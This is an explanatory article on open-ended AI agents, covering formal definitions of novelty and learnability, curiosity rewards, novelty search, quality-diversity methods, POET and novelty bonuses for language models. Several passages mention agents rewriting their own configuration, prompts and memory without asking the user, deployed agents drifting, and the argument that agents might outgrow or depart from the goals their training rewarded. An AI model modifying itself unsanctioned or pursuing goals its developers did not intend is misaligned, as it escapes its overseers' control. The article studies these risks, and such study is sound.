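# Open-Ended AI Agents and Whether Safety Must Come Before Their Deployment

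## What makes an AI agent open-ended?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and takes actions over many steps, often with a memory of what it has done and tools such as a web browser. Many agents now run on a foundation model, a large model (typically a language model) trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. An ordinary agent stops when it finishes its task, whereas an open-ended agent has no end point. It keeps producing behaviours, programs, designs or theories that are new to the people watching it, and what they learn from the earlier ones helps them understand the later ones.

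Biological evolution and human science are the usual examples of processes that work this way, and many researchers would like a machine that does. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, claims that no system could count as superhuman intelligence without this property. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that because of the same property, developers should deal with the safety of open-ended agents before deploying them. Both claims depend on the exact meaning of "open-ended", but the term has lacked an exact meaning for most of its history.

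Attempts to define open-endedness often use two terms, "artifact" and "observer". An artifact is anything the system produces that an observer can examine, such as a program, a theorem, a move in a game, or the agent's whole policy (its rule for choosing actions) at one moment in training. The observer is a person or another model that examines the artifacts, learns from them and tries to predict the next ones.

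### From artificial life to machine learning

*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of "open-ended" for machines to a 1969 article by A. V. Reader. Reader argued that people can keep mastering new tasks without limit, so a machine could keep passing for a person only if its abilities were also unlimited.

Researchers first tested the idea at length in artificial life, a field that studies living processes by imitating them, often in software. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, short programs copied themselves, mutated, and competed for processor time and memory. Ray wrote only the first self-copying program. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes what followed as an arms race, in which parasites and then hyperparasites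 evolved among the programs. But *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) reported that most worlds of this kind soon settle into a near-stable state where nothing qualitatively new appears, and that none had yet been interesting enough to make a researcher reluctant to switch it off.

One artificial world, Geb, did pass a formal test for unbounded evolution. The test tracked how long advantageous genes persisted, on the assumption that a gene must be useful if selection has not removed it. Soros and Stanley (2014) noted in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* that critics dispute this assumption, and that no scientist had suggested that Geb or any other artificial world matched the inventiveness of nature. A system could therefore pass the test without being as inventive as people had wanted.

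Machine-learning researchers usually use what Ecoffet and colleagues call directed search. They write a function that measures the desired outcome, then adjust parameters until the system scores well. This method suits research rather poorly, because nobody can say in advance which idea will succeed. For many years, the AI community could not tell that deep neural networks would work. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions that may produce valuable things among many others. This approach had become fashionable by 2022. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from that year that used the term "open-ended learning", and found that very few tried to define it.

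### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues proposed the following definition, which Sheth and colleagues adopted for their safety argument. A system produces a sequence of artifacts. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts forms a statistical model and uses it to predict a later artifact $T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how bad that prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over any randomness in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if two conditions hold.

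Novelty:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer stops learning at any point, then for every artifact produced after that point, there is a later one that the observer would predict less accurately.

Learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Now hold the target artifact still and let the observer see more of the history before predicting it. The prediction gets better.

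To see how the two fit together, suppose an observer that has learned from the first $t$ artifacts has an expected loss of $T-t$ on artifact $T$.

| Artifacts seen so far | Loss on artifact 5 | Loss on artifact 6 | Loss on artifact 7 | Loss on artifact 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| $t=2$ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| $t=3$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| $t=4$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The system is novel because the loss increases along every row, since moving from $T$ to $T'=T+1$ adds one to the loss however large $T$ already was. It is also learnable because the loss decreases down every column, where $T-t'$ is smaller than $T-t$ whenever $t'$ is larger than $t$. An observer who keeps learning and always predicts just the next artifact has a constant loss of 1, so they never catch up with the system or fall further behind.

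A simple random walk produces exactly these numbers. A counter moves one step right each time a fair coin lands heads and one step left each time it lands tails, and its successive positions are the artifacts. After $t$ tosses, the best forecast is that the counter will stay where it is, and the expected squared error of that forecast at toss $T$ is $T-t$. The counter is therefore open-ended for an observer who scores squared error, though hardly anyone would call it inventive.

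The problem with this definition is that it depends on what the observer chooses to predict. Hughes and colleagues build interestingness into the observer's loss rather than treating it as a separate condition, so the interesting parts of an artifact are whichever parts the observer decides to learn about. They require the observer to fix the loss in advance and without knowledge of the system, since otherwise it could ignore the artifacts and find interest in its own inventions. The observer still has many losses to choose from. Anyone who claims that a system is open-ended should therefore state the loss, because how impressive the claim is depends on it.

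Two imaginary televisions illustrate what the definition excludes. The first shows uniform random noise. An observer gradually learns that every pixel value is equally likely, and then has nothing left to learn, although each frame differs from the last. The rows of the table are flat from the beginning because every frame comes from the same distribution, so even a beginner's expected error is the same for the next frame as for the millionth. The noise therefore fails the novelty requirement.

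The other television shows a channel for a while and then jumps to an unrelated one with its own arbitrary statistics. The observer may well be surprised at every jump. But the old channels give no information about the next one, so watching more of them does not help the observer predict it. The columns therefore do not fall, and the learnability condition is not met.

Read strictly, the learnability condition is demanding because it requires every additional artifact to help with every later one, and real histories contain dead ends and distractions. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a softer version, which allows the loss not to fall as long as the probability of this stays below some small $\delta$. The novelty condition is lax. It requires only that the loss keep rising, by any amount, so a system whose surprises dwindle almost to nothing would qualify. For example, if the loss were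 $1-1/(1+T-t)$ instead of $T-t$, both conditions would still hold, but the loss would rise from 0.5 towards 1 without ever reaching it.

They also restate the idea in terms of compression, and conjecture that the two versions agree under suitable conditions. In this version, the observer is a program that encodes each artifact as a string of bits. Novelty means that, for a fixed history, later artifacts keep needing longer strings. Learnability means that the program can encode artifacts in shorter strings when it has a longer history.

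### The observer and the time horizon

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer, because the loss is the observer's own. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find each design unpredictable and could never learn the principles behind it. A far more knowledgeable alien would understand every design and be surprised by none. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs both surprising and instructive, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

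Something similar happens with a real system, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself. Here the artifacts are its successive policies. Professional players studied moves they would have thought improbable and played better as a result, but later versions still beat them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would find nothing new in any version. An average club player would eventually stop learning because the style had become too strange to imitate. So a system can stop being open-ended for people while it is still improving, once they can no longer follow it. Open-endedness therefore depends on the observer, but once someone has fixed the observer and the loss, experiments can provide evidence on whether the conditions hold.

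Time matters as well. Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended for an observer if both conditions hold over any period, however long, and finitely open-ended if they hold only up to some horizon $\tau$. (The finite version needs a slightly loose reading. If everything must happen before $\tau$, the last artifact has no later one to be harder than it, so novelty can only mean that the loss goes on rising until about then.)

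Their example of the finite kind is AdA (Adaptive Agent), which DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained in a simulated three-dimensional world that builds tasks out of simple goals and rules (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). During training, an automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. Bringing one pair of objects together creates the cube, bringing another pair together destroys things the agent needs, and nobody tells the agent which pair is which. It gets several attempts and keeps its memory between them. On over 80 per cent of 1,000 tasks it had not trained on, the single-agent version of AdA scored better with more attempts. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved over about the same number of attempts as human players did.

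Hughes and colleagues treat the saved versions of AdA from successive points in training as the artifacts. Someone trying to predict what the next version can do would keep finding new abilities, and the curriculum orders those abilities in a way a person can learn. They write that novelty starts to level off after about a month of training because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network are limited. They conclude that AdA is finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month.

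That figure is less certain than it looks. The Adaptive Agents Team reports that the whole run took about five weeks, one to train a smaller teacher network and four to train AdA, and that AdA "had not reached convergence" at the end. In a separate set of experiments on network size, gains had slowed for every model. So a month is roughly how long training lasted, and the evidence for a plateau is a slowing of test scores, which don't measure a person's errors in predicting the next version. Hughes and colleagues give 25 billion as the number of possible tasks, but that was the pool the team sampled beforehand, and the world allows more than $10^{40}$. Enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion had already raised scores, more so for the larger of two networks. AdA must plateau eventually because it is a finite network with a finite set of tasks, but that could happen well after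 a month.

AdA's network weights do not change after training, and its memory resets after each task, so the finished agent adapts for a few minutes and then starts afresh. The open-ended part might instead be the training process, which produced one version of the agent after another. When someone calls an agent open-ended, it therefore helps to know whether they mean the agent in use or the process that makes agents.

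The observer's limits can also set the horizon. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading Wikipedia in a well-chosen order. Articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones, until the reader's memory is full. The reader then forgets what a derivative is and can't understand the article on the chain rule, so Wikipedia is no longer learnable for that reader even though its content hasn't changed.

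### Rival definitions

Russell Standish's 2003 work defined open-endedness as the continual production of novelty. Soros and Stanley, who are often cited for a definition, used his and added a hypothesis that an evolving system must meet four conditions to be open-ended. First, individuals must meet some nontrivial minimum standard before they can reproduce. Second, new individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard, much as trees had to exist before giraffes could evolve. Third, individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. Fourth, the way the system encodes individuals must not limit their size and complexity.

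To try this out they built a world called Chromaria, whose coloured creatures each get one chance to plant themselves, and succeed only where the surroundings match their own colours. Every creature that plants changes the surroundings for later ones. When Soros and Stanley removed one of the four conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated. That supports the claim that the condition matters, in one small world. It cannot show that the four together are enough, and the two authors left that open. (Taylor, with a partly overlapping list of five requirements, did claim that his were enough.)

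Conditions like these describe what an engineer should build, whereas the two conditions from Hughes and colleagues apply to what the system produces. AlphaGo contains no reproducing individuals, so the four conditions don't apply to it, but it can still be open-ended for a professional player by the other two.

Sigaud and colleagues come much closer. They define a process as open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later generate something new from that observer's perspective. Such a process must generate infinitely many distinct things, since their count eventually passes any number $N$. But the observer decides what counts as "new", and Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient observer would accept many processes as open-ended. An agent whose goal is to count to ever higher numbers qualifies, as does one that aims at ever higher speeds converging on its maximum. They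 suggest either using stricter observers, who insist on something substantially new, or requiring that new spaces of goals keep appearing, not just new goals within one space.

Hughes and colleagues fill the gap by defining "new" as "hard to predict for someone who has learned from the past". Counting then doesn't qualify as open-ended, because an observer who has learned the rule "add one" makes no errors. The noisy television doesn't qualify either, although under the other definition a lenient observer could count every frame as new. The coin-driven counter qualifies under both definitions, since it keeps reaching positions it has never been in before.

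Under the stricter definition, from Hughes and colleagues, a system can be unpredictable without being open-ended. If a system produced endlessly different behaviour from which no person could learn anything, a human observer would consider it open-ended under Sigaud and colleagues' definition but not under the stricter one.

Under either definition, nobody can confirm unlimited open-endedness by observation, because the conditions cover an endless future. Sigaud and colleagues suggest extrapolating from the total number of novel goals an agent discovers over its life. The agent is open-ended if that total grows steadily, or even logarithmically, but not if it is approaching a constant. The AdA run shows how hard it can be to tell which is happening. Logarithmic growth keeps slowing without ever stopping, so over a few weeks it can look much the same as growth that is about to level off.

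### From static models to open-ended agents

A foundation model trained on a fixed body of data can write an unlimited number of different texts. Hughes and colleagues nevertheless hold that it is not open-ended for any observer who can model its training data, for the same reason that a noisy television is not. The model could learn the data only because the data had a learnable distribution. An observer can in principle learn the same distribution, and then only chance variation remains. The argument does not depend on how capable the model is. If the outputs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, a frozen observer expects the same loss on every one, so the outputs do not meet the novelty condition.

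How much this argument proves again depends on the observer. No person can model the training data of a large language model, and Hughes and colleagues concede that such a model may look open-ended to someone with limited memory if the subject is broad enough. If open-endedness is judged relative to an observer, a model that looks open-ended to a person for a long time is close to being finitely open-ended for that person. They also concede that the distribution is not strictly fixed, because developers periodically retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' own conversations. They further concede that a model's output depends on its context, the text it is given at the time. If each output can be added to the context for the next one, and something outside the model checks which outputs are good, the draws are no longer independent and the argument fails.

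Most current agents exploit one or both of these loopholes. Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents. Memory-augmented language models and self-evolving agents (agents that update their own model, memory, tools or workflow from experience) lie along it. The two conditions help to place particular kinds of agent on this continuum.

An agent with lasting memory is not fully static, because what it does next month depends on what it stores this month. But if its underlying model stays the same, any novelty has to come from what enters its memory, so an agent that handles similar requests every day may never behave in surprising ways.

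An agent that modifies itself can go further. Sheth and colleagues point to add-ons for the OpenClaw agent software that let an agent rewrite its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. However, Sigaud and colleagues observe that a learning agent may switch forever among a finite set of policies without generating anything new, and a self-modifying agent could do the same.

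Long-running searches that build new artifacts from the best or most unusual of their earlier ones have the strongest claim to being open-ended. The robot-training system POET worked this way in simulation, as does the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The artifacts are learnable because each is a small step from a known one. Whether new ones stay novel depends on the size of the search space. Hughes and colleagues judge that POET would level off once its agents could cross every terrain its settings could describe.

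It is unsettled whether any system of 2025 or 2026 has met the definition over a long period. Sheth and colleagues write that fully open-ended systems are "not yet widely deployed", which does not rule out a success in a laboratory. They also report incidents in which the behaviour of agents in use drifted over time. Such drift is compatible with open-endedness but does not establish it, because nobody measured an observer's loss in those cases.

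A convincing answer would require a much larger version of the table above, with real numbers in it. Researchers would choose an observer and a loss before the system started, save copies of the observer at intervals over months, and score each copy on the artifacts produced after it was saved. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the observer could be people giving ratings, a language model acting as judge, or a statistical model that learns as the artifacts arrive. Only the human ratings bear directly on whether a system is open-ended for people, but they are the slowest to collect.

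## How do curiosity and the search for novelty produce behaviour nobody specified?

The two conditions for open-endedness describe what a system produces but not how to build it. Most builders start by rewarding the system for unfamiliar behaviour, either in addition to the usual reward for success or instead of it. In reinforcement learning, a single agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the highest-scoring ones with small random changes, and repeats. With either method, the designer decides how to measure unfamiliarity, but finds out which behaviours are unfamiliar only by running the system.

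### Rewarding prediction errors

A reinforcement-learning agent normally gets its reward from a task, such as the points in a video game. This works badly when rewards are rare, because an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach the first one and so has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself, can fill the gap. The total reward at step $t$ is then

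$$r_t = r^e_t + r^i_t$$

where $r^e_t$ comes from the task and $r^i_t$ is intrinsic.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, based the intrinsic reward on the agent's error in predicting what its own actions will lead to. Researchers call this kind of reward "curiosity". The obvious way to compute it is to predict the next image pixel by pixel, but then an agent looking at leaves in a breeze would never stop earning reward, because it could never predict where each leaf will be. (This is the noisy television again.) Pathak and colleagues avoid the trap by predicting only those features of the image that bear on the agent's actions:

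1. A network $\phi$ turns the current observation $s_t$ and the next one $s_{t+1}$ into short lists of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. An inverse model takes both lists and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took in between. Training on this guess pushes $\phi$ to keep information about whatever the agent can affect, and gives it no reason to keep information about leaves.
3. A forward model takes $\phi(s_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
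4. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the error of that prediction, with $\eta$ as a scaling factor:

$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert_2^2$$

The forward model keeps learning from the agent's experience, so its prediction errors shrink in familiar places and the agent has to go elsewhere to get more reward.

They tested this in a nine-room map from the game Doom, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When the vest was about 350 steps away by an efficient route, an ordinary agent never found it, and neither did one that predicted pixels. The agent with the four-step reward got a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, though each method had only three. In an easier version, their agent still got a perfect score when white noise replaced 40 per cent of its view.

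They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game, so it gets more curiosity reward by surviving. The agent got no further than a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. On the third level, it covered a mean distance of 319 with the skills it brought from level one, but only 98 after more training on curiosity alone. It had reached a point it could not pass, and the area before that point had become predictable, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its behaviour deteriorated.

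Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, so nothing marked death as bad. The agents still beat a randomly acting agent's score in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the method used to compute features. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and what happens next becomes harder to predict. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore learned to stay alive and clear bricks, which also scores points.

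Burda and colleagues attribute this to game designers, who are good at arranging a world so that progress keeps revealing new things. In games where the score had little to do with exploration, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random. So these results do not show that curiosity leads to useful behaviour in general, because in the successful games a human designer had already arranged the world so that seeking novelty would lead to it.

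### A prediction problem without chance in it

Features chosen by an inverse model do not remove every source of noise, because some randomness affects the agent itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, therefore changed the question that the agent has to answer. They give a neural network $f$ random weights and never train it. A second network $\hat f$ tries to match its output on each observation $x$ that the agent meets, and the intrinsic reward is the mismatch:

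$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The random network's output is meaningless but always the same for a given observation, so chance cannot make it unpredictable. The second network, with weights $\theta$, becomes accurate on observations like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others. Its error is therefore a rough measure of how unusual an observation is.

The team compared this bonus with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation and with no bonus at all, on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. These are the final mean scores:

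| Game | Random network bonus | Next-observation bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

The method became well known for its large gain on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player explores rooms full of traps and locked doors. With no game reward, one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game repeat some actions at random, so an agent at a doorway could not predict which room it would be in next, and its prediction errors never went away.

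An agent trained with the random network bonus often started playing with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it could reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suspect that dangerous moments are hard to reach and survive, so the agent rarely experiences them and they stay unfamiliar for longer.

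Curiosity made one agent avoid death in *Breakout* and another seek out danger in *Montezuma's Revenge*, although nobody rewarded either behaviour. Each agent went wherever its predictor had been trained least, and whether that was safe depended on the game.

The bonus also does little to help the agent find long-term plans. Finishing the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* requires saving two keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier brings an immediate reward. The agent rarely stumbled on this plan.

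### Rewarding learning progress

A different way to deal with noise is to reward the fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself, an idea that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In a simple version, the agent meets an experience $x$, updates its model from weights $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and receives

$$r^i_t = \ell(\theta_t, x) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, x)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that experience. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin and codes heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. A reward for prediction error would go on paying 0.25 forever. A reward for learning progress pays nothing once the model has settled on 0.5. If the agent instead finds a lever that opens a door, and its error falls from 1 to 0.4 to 0.1 over two tries, it earns 0.6 and then 0.3, and then it has little left to gain.

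This reward comes closest to the definition by Hughes and colleagues, because the agent receives it only for experiences that improve its predictions. But the observer here is the agent's own model, so an agent that keeps receiving this reward is not necessarily open-ended to a human observer.

Learning progress is also hard to compute. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a feasible way to measure it, and a year later the random network team judged that existing methods needed a lot of computation and were difficult to scale. Both teams used prediction errors because they were easy to compute.

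### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, applied the idea of novelty to evolutionary computation and dropped the task reward altogether. Designers in that field usually write a fitness function, which scores each candidate by how close it comes to the goal. Lehman and Stanley argue that such a score can lead a search into a dead end. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart seems like the way out, but you first have to push them together.

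Their algorithm, novelty search, scores a candidate by how different its behaviour is from earlier behaviour. The designer chooses what to record about a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two records. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$, taken from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. If $\rho(x)$ is above a threshold, $x$ joins the archive. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce.

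Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, the record is the point where a robot stops, and distance is the squared straight-line distance, as in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. Let $k=3$. Four earlier robots stopped at the points in the left-hand column. Robot A now stops at (1, 1) and robot B at (5, 3).

| Earlier stopping point | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B |
|---|---|---|
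| (0, 0) | 2 | 34 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 26 |
| (6, 6) | 50 | 10 |

The three smallest distances for A are 1, 2 and 2, so its novelty is $5/3 \approx 1.7$. For B they are 10, 25 and 26, so its novelty is $61/3 \approx 20.3$. B is far more likely to reproduce. If the exit is at (2, 2), A stopped closer to it, but that doesn't affect the scores. If B joins the archive and a later robot also stops at (5, 3), the later robot's three smallest distances are 0, 10 and 25, so it scores only $35/3 \approx 11.7$ for the same behaviour.

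In the maze experiments, small neural networks steered simulated robots. An existing algorithm called NEAT evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three kinds of score: novelty, fitness (how close the robot stopped to the exit), and random numbers. They counted the runs in which at least one robot reached the exit.

| Maze | Novelty | Fitness | Random |
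|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

A later passage in the same paper reports four successes for fitness-based search on the hard maze instead of three. On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for fitness-based search. The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and populations selected for fitness got stuck in them. Novelty search gives robots little credit for ending in a dead end once a few others have stopped there.

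When two outer walls were removed, robots could wander into empty space, where every new spot counted as novel, and novelty search did not significantly outperform fitness-based search. The walls had provided some of the guidance that a designer would otherwise have to supply. In a closed maze, a robot that must keep stopping in new places eventually has to learn to steer around walls, and it runs out of new places other than the exit.

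A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), proposes the general hypothesis that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them. The hard maze result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because straight-line distance is a poor guide in a maze full of dead ends that point at the exit. A score based on the remaining length of the route would not have misled the search. But a designer would need to know the route already to write that score, so the result matters mainly for problems where nobody knows the route.

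A second experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* is more telling because it had no deliberately built dead ends. It evolved controllers for a two-legged robot in a physics simulator. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average before falling or running out of time, against 2.88 metres for a score that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance score walked 6.8. Early attempts at a walking rhythm tend to make a robot fall over, so a distance score rejects them, whereas novelty search keeps them if the robot falls in a new way.

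The results also depend on what the designer records about behaviour. When the two researchers recorded only a robot's distance from the exit, instead of the point where it stopped, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The search now treated robots in quite different corridors as the same if they were equally far from the exit. But recording as many as 200 positions along a robot's path made no significant difference.

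### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search does not refine what it finds, because a better version of a familiar behaviour is not novel. Quality-diversity search is a family of methods that look for many different behaviours and also for a good example of each. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known one, MAP-Elites, in 2015. The designer divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells, and the archive $A$ holds at most one solution per cell. The program then repeats a short loop. It picks a stored solution at random, makes a slightly altered copy $x'$, and tests the copy to find its performance $f(x')$ and the cell $c$ it belongs to. The copy takes the cell on one condition:

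$$A(c) \leftarrow x' \quad \text{if } A(c) \text{ is empty or } f(x') > f(A(c))$$

Suppose a designer divides walking robots into a grid by height and weight, and a program keeps an archive of the fastest robot in each cell. A slow, heavy robot stays in the archive as long as it is the fastest of its height and weight, even if every light robot is faster. A modified copy of it may later become a fast, light robot that no change to the existing light ones would have produced. The archive therefore keeps intermediate designs that a search for the single fastest robot would discard. But because the designer sets the grid before the search begins, the program can only improve existing kinds of robot once every cell is full.

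POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, gets around part of this limit by changing the tasks as well as the agents. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built it in 2019 for a simulated two-legged walker that has to cross obstacle courses. POET starts with an easy course and one agent, and then repeats these steps:

1. It makes altered copies of the courses whose agents already do well, for example with rougher ground, wider gaps or taller stumps.
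2. It discards the new courses that are far too easy or far too hard for the present agents, and among the rest it prefers those least like earlier courses.
3. It trains each agent on its own course.
4. From time to time it tries agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, it takes over the course.

The POET paper reports that POET solved courses that an agent could not learn by training on them directly. Training on a sequence of increasingly hard courses leading straight to the same goal also failed on the hardest ones. The transfers in step 4 help explain this. An agent may learn a way of moving on one course that later proves useful on another, and nobody planning a direct route would have thought to include the first course.

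### Novelty bonuses for language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups added rewards of this kind to the training of language models. A language model already trained on a great deal of human text does not start out acting at random, so it needs less help finding its first reward. The bonus is usually added because reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more and more alike. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives this reason for rewarding reasoning steps to which the model assigned a low probability. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a prediction-error module like that of Pathak and colleagues, also to make the output more varied. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead measures novelty from the model's internal activations, on the grounds that prediction-error methods need extra networks that become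 cumbersome with large models.

The noise problem also occurs in text, since nonsense is hard to predict. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of these methods, warns that a model can raise its novelty score by producing incoherent text. Developers therefore tie the bonus to success at the task. In *CDE* (2025), the bonus for surprising output can be no larger than $|r|/\kappa$, where $r$ is the task reward and $\kappa$ is a number the developer picks. If $\kappa$ were 4, a task reward of 1 would allow a bonus of at most 0.25, and a task reward of 0 would allow none. *ExTra* (2026) compares each answer with the model's earlier answers to the same question and rewards novelty only when the answer is correct.

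All of these bonuses apply to a model's answers or reasoning. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested one on an agent that looks up paragraphs to answer questions. The ordinary agent got a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. A second agent was trained on

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{explore}}$$

where $R_{\text{explore}}$ was 1 if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The ordinary agent showed the larger gain in what it could solve. The suggested reason is that the underlying model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, so a bonus for variety had little to add.

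This is one experiment with one bonus size, and the comparison is uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the second agent's training at step 700 of 1,000. The bonus also didn't use an archive of past searches, so an agent could keep earning it by cycling through the same few searches, as long as they differed within each batch. The result is evidence against the idea that language-model agents generally need a novelty bonus, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if novelty were its main reward. Capping the bonus, or giving it only for correct answers, deliberately keeps novelty from becoming the main reward. For now, the clearest evidence of what happens when it does comes from the games, mazes and walking robots.

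### Why steering is indirect

Ecoffet and colleagues describe the purpose of an open-ended search at three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including the unstated hope that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn.

In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want directly. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is more of a guess about what will lead to the desired result. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that reaches the exit of a maze, but they rewarded robots for stopping somewhere new. This was nearly the same as rewarding robots for reaching the exit when the maze was closed, but not when two of its walls were missing. Ecoffet and colleagues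 compare the designer to a regulator of an economy, who can set the rules but cannot choose the products.

The maze robots have little of the third level, because their networks did not learn during a trial. To illustrate that level, Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective had been a beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Woolley and Stanley also point out that nobody set flight or human intelligence as a goal in advance, yet evolution produced both. It also gave humans incentives of their own, such as hunger and sexual desire, which led to survival and reproduction in our ancestors' environment. When the environment changed, these incentives served those ends less well. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does, and birth control separates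 sex from reproduction.

Ecoffet and colleagues accept the usual lesson for AI, that agents may come to pursue something other than what their training rewarded. They add that much of what people value exists because humans departed in the same way from what evolution rewarded. Humans can reason about where their desires came from and decide to pursue other things. If everyone devoted themselves to having as many descendants as possible, creativity, love and justice would be wasteful. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that a designer of open-ended systems might sometimes want agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them, whereas most safety research tries to keep an agent's incentives close to the designer's.

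This argument rests on judging the result of evolution by human values, which naturally favour humans. If a designer had run evolution to make as many copies of certain genes as possible, that designer would regard people who use contraception as a failure. An AI developer is in that designer's position. The analogy gives some reason to expect agents to drift away from what their training rewarded, but no reason to expect them to drift towards what the developer values. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether such agents would share human values or respect people. They note that the answer may depend in part on whether there are objective moral truths that any rational agent would come to accept.

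Another difficulty is that human evolution happened only once. Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution ran again from the start, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues write that the relevant experiments and natural cases do not settle the question.

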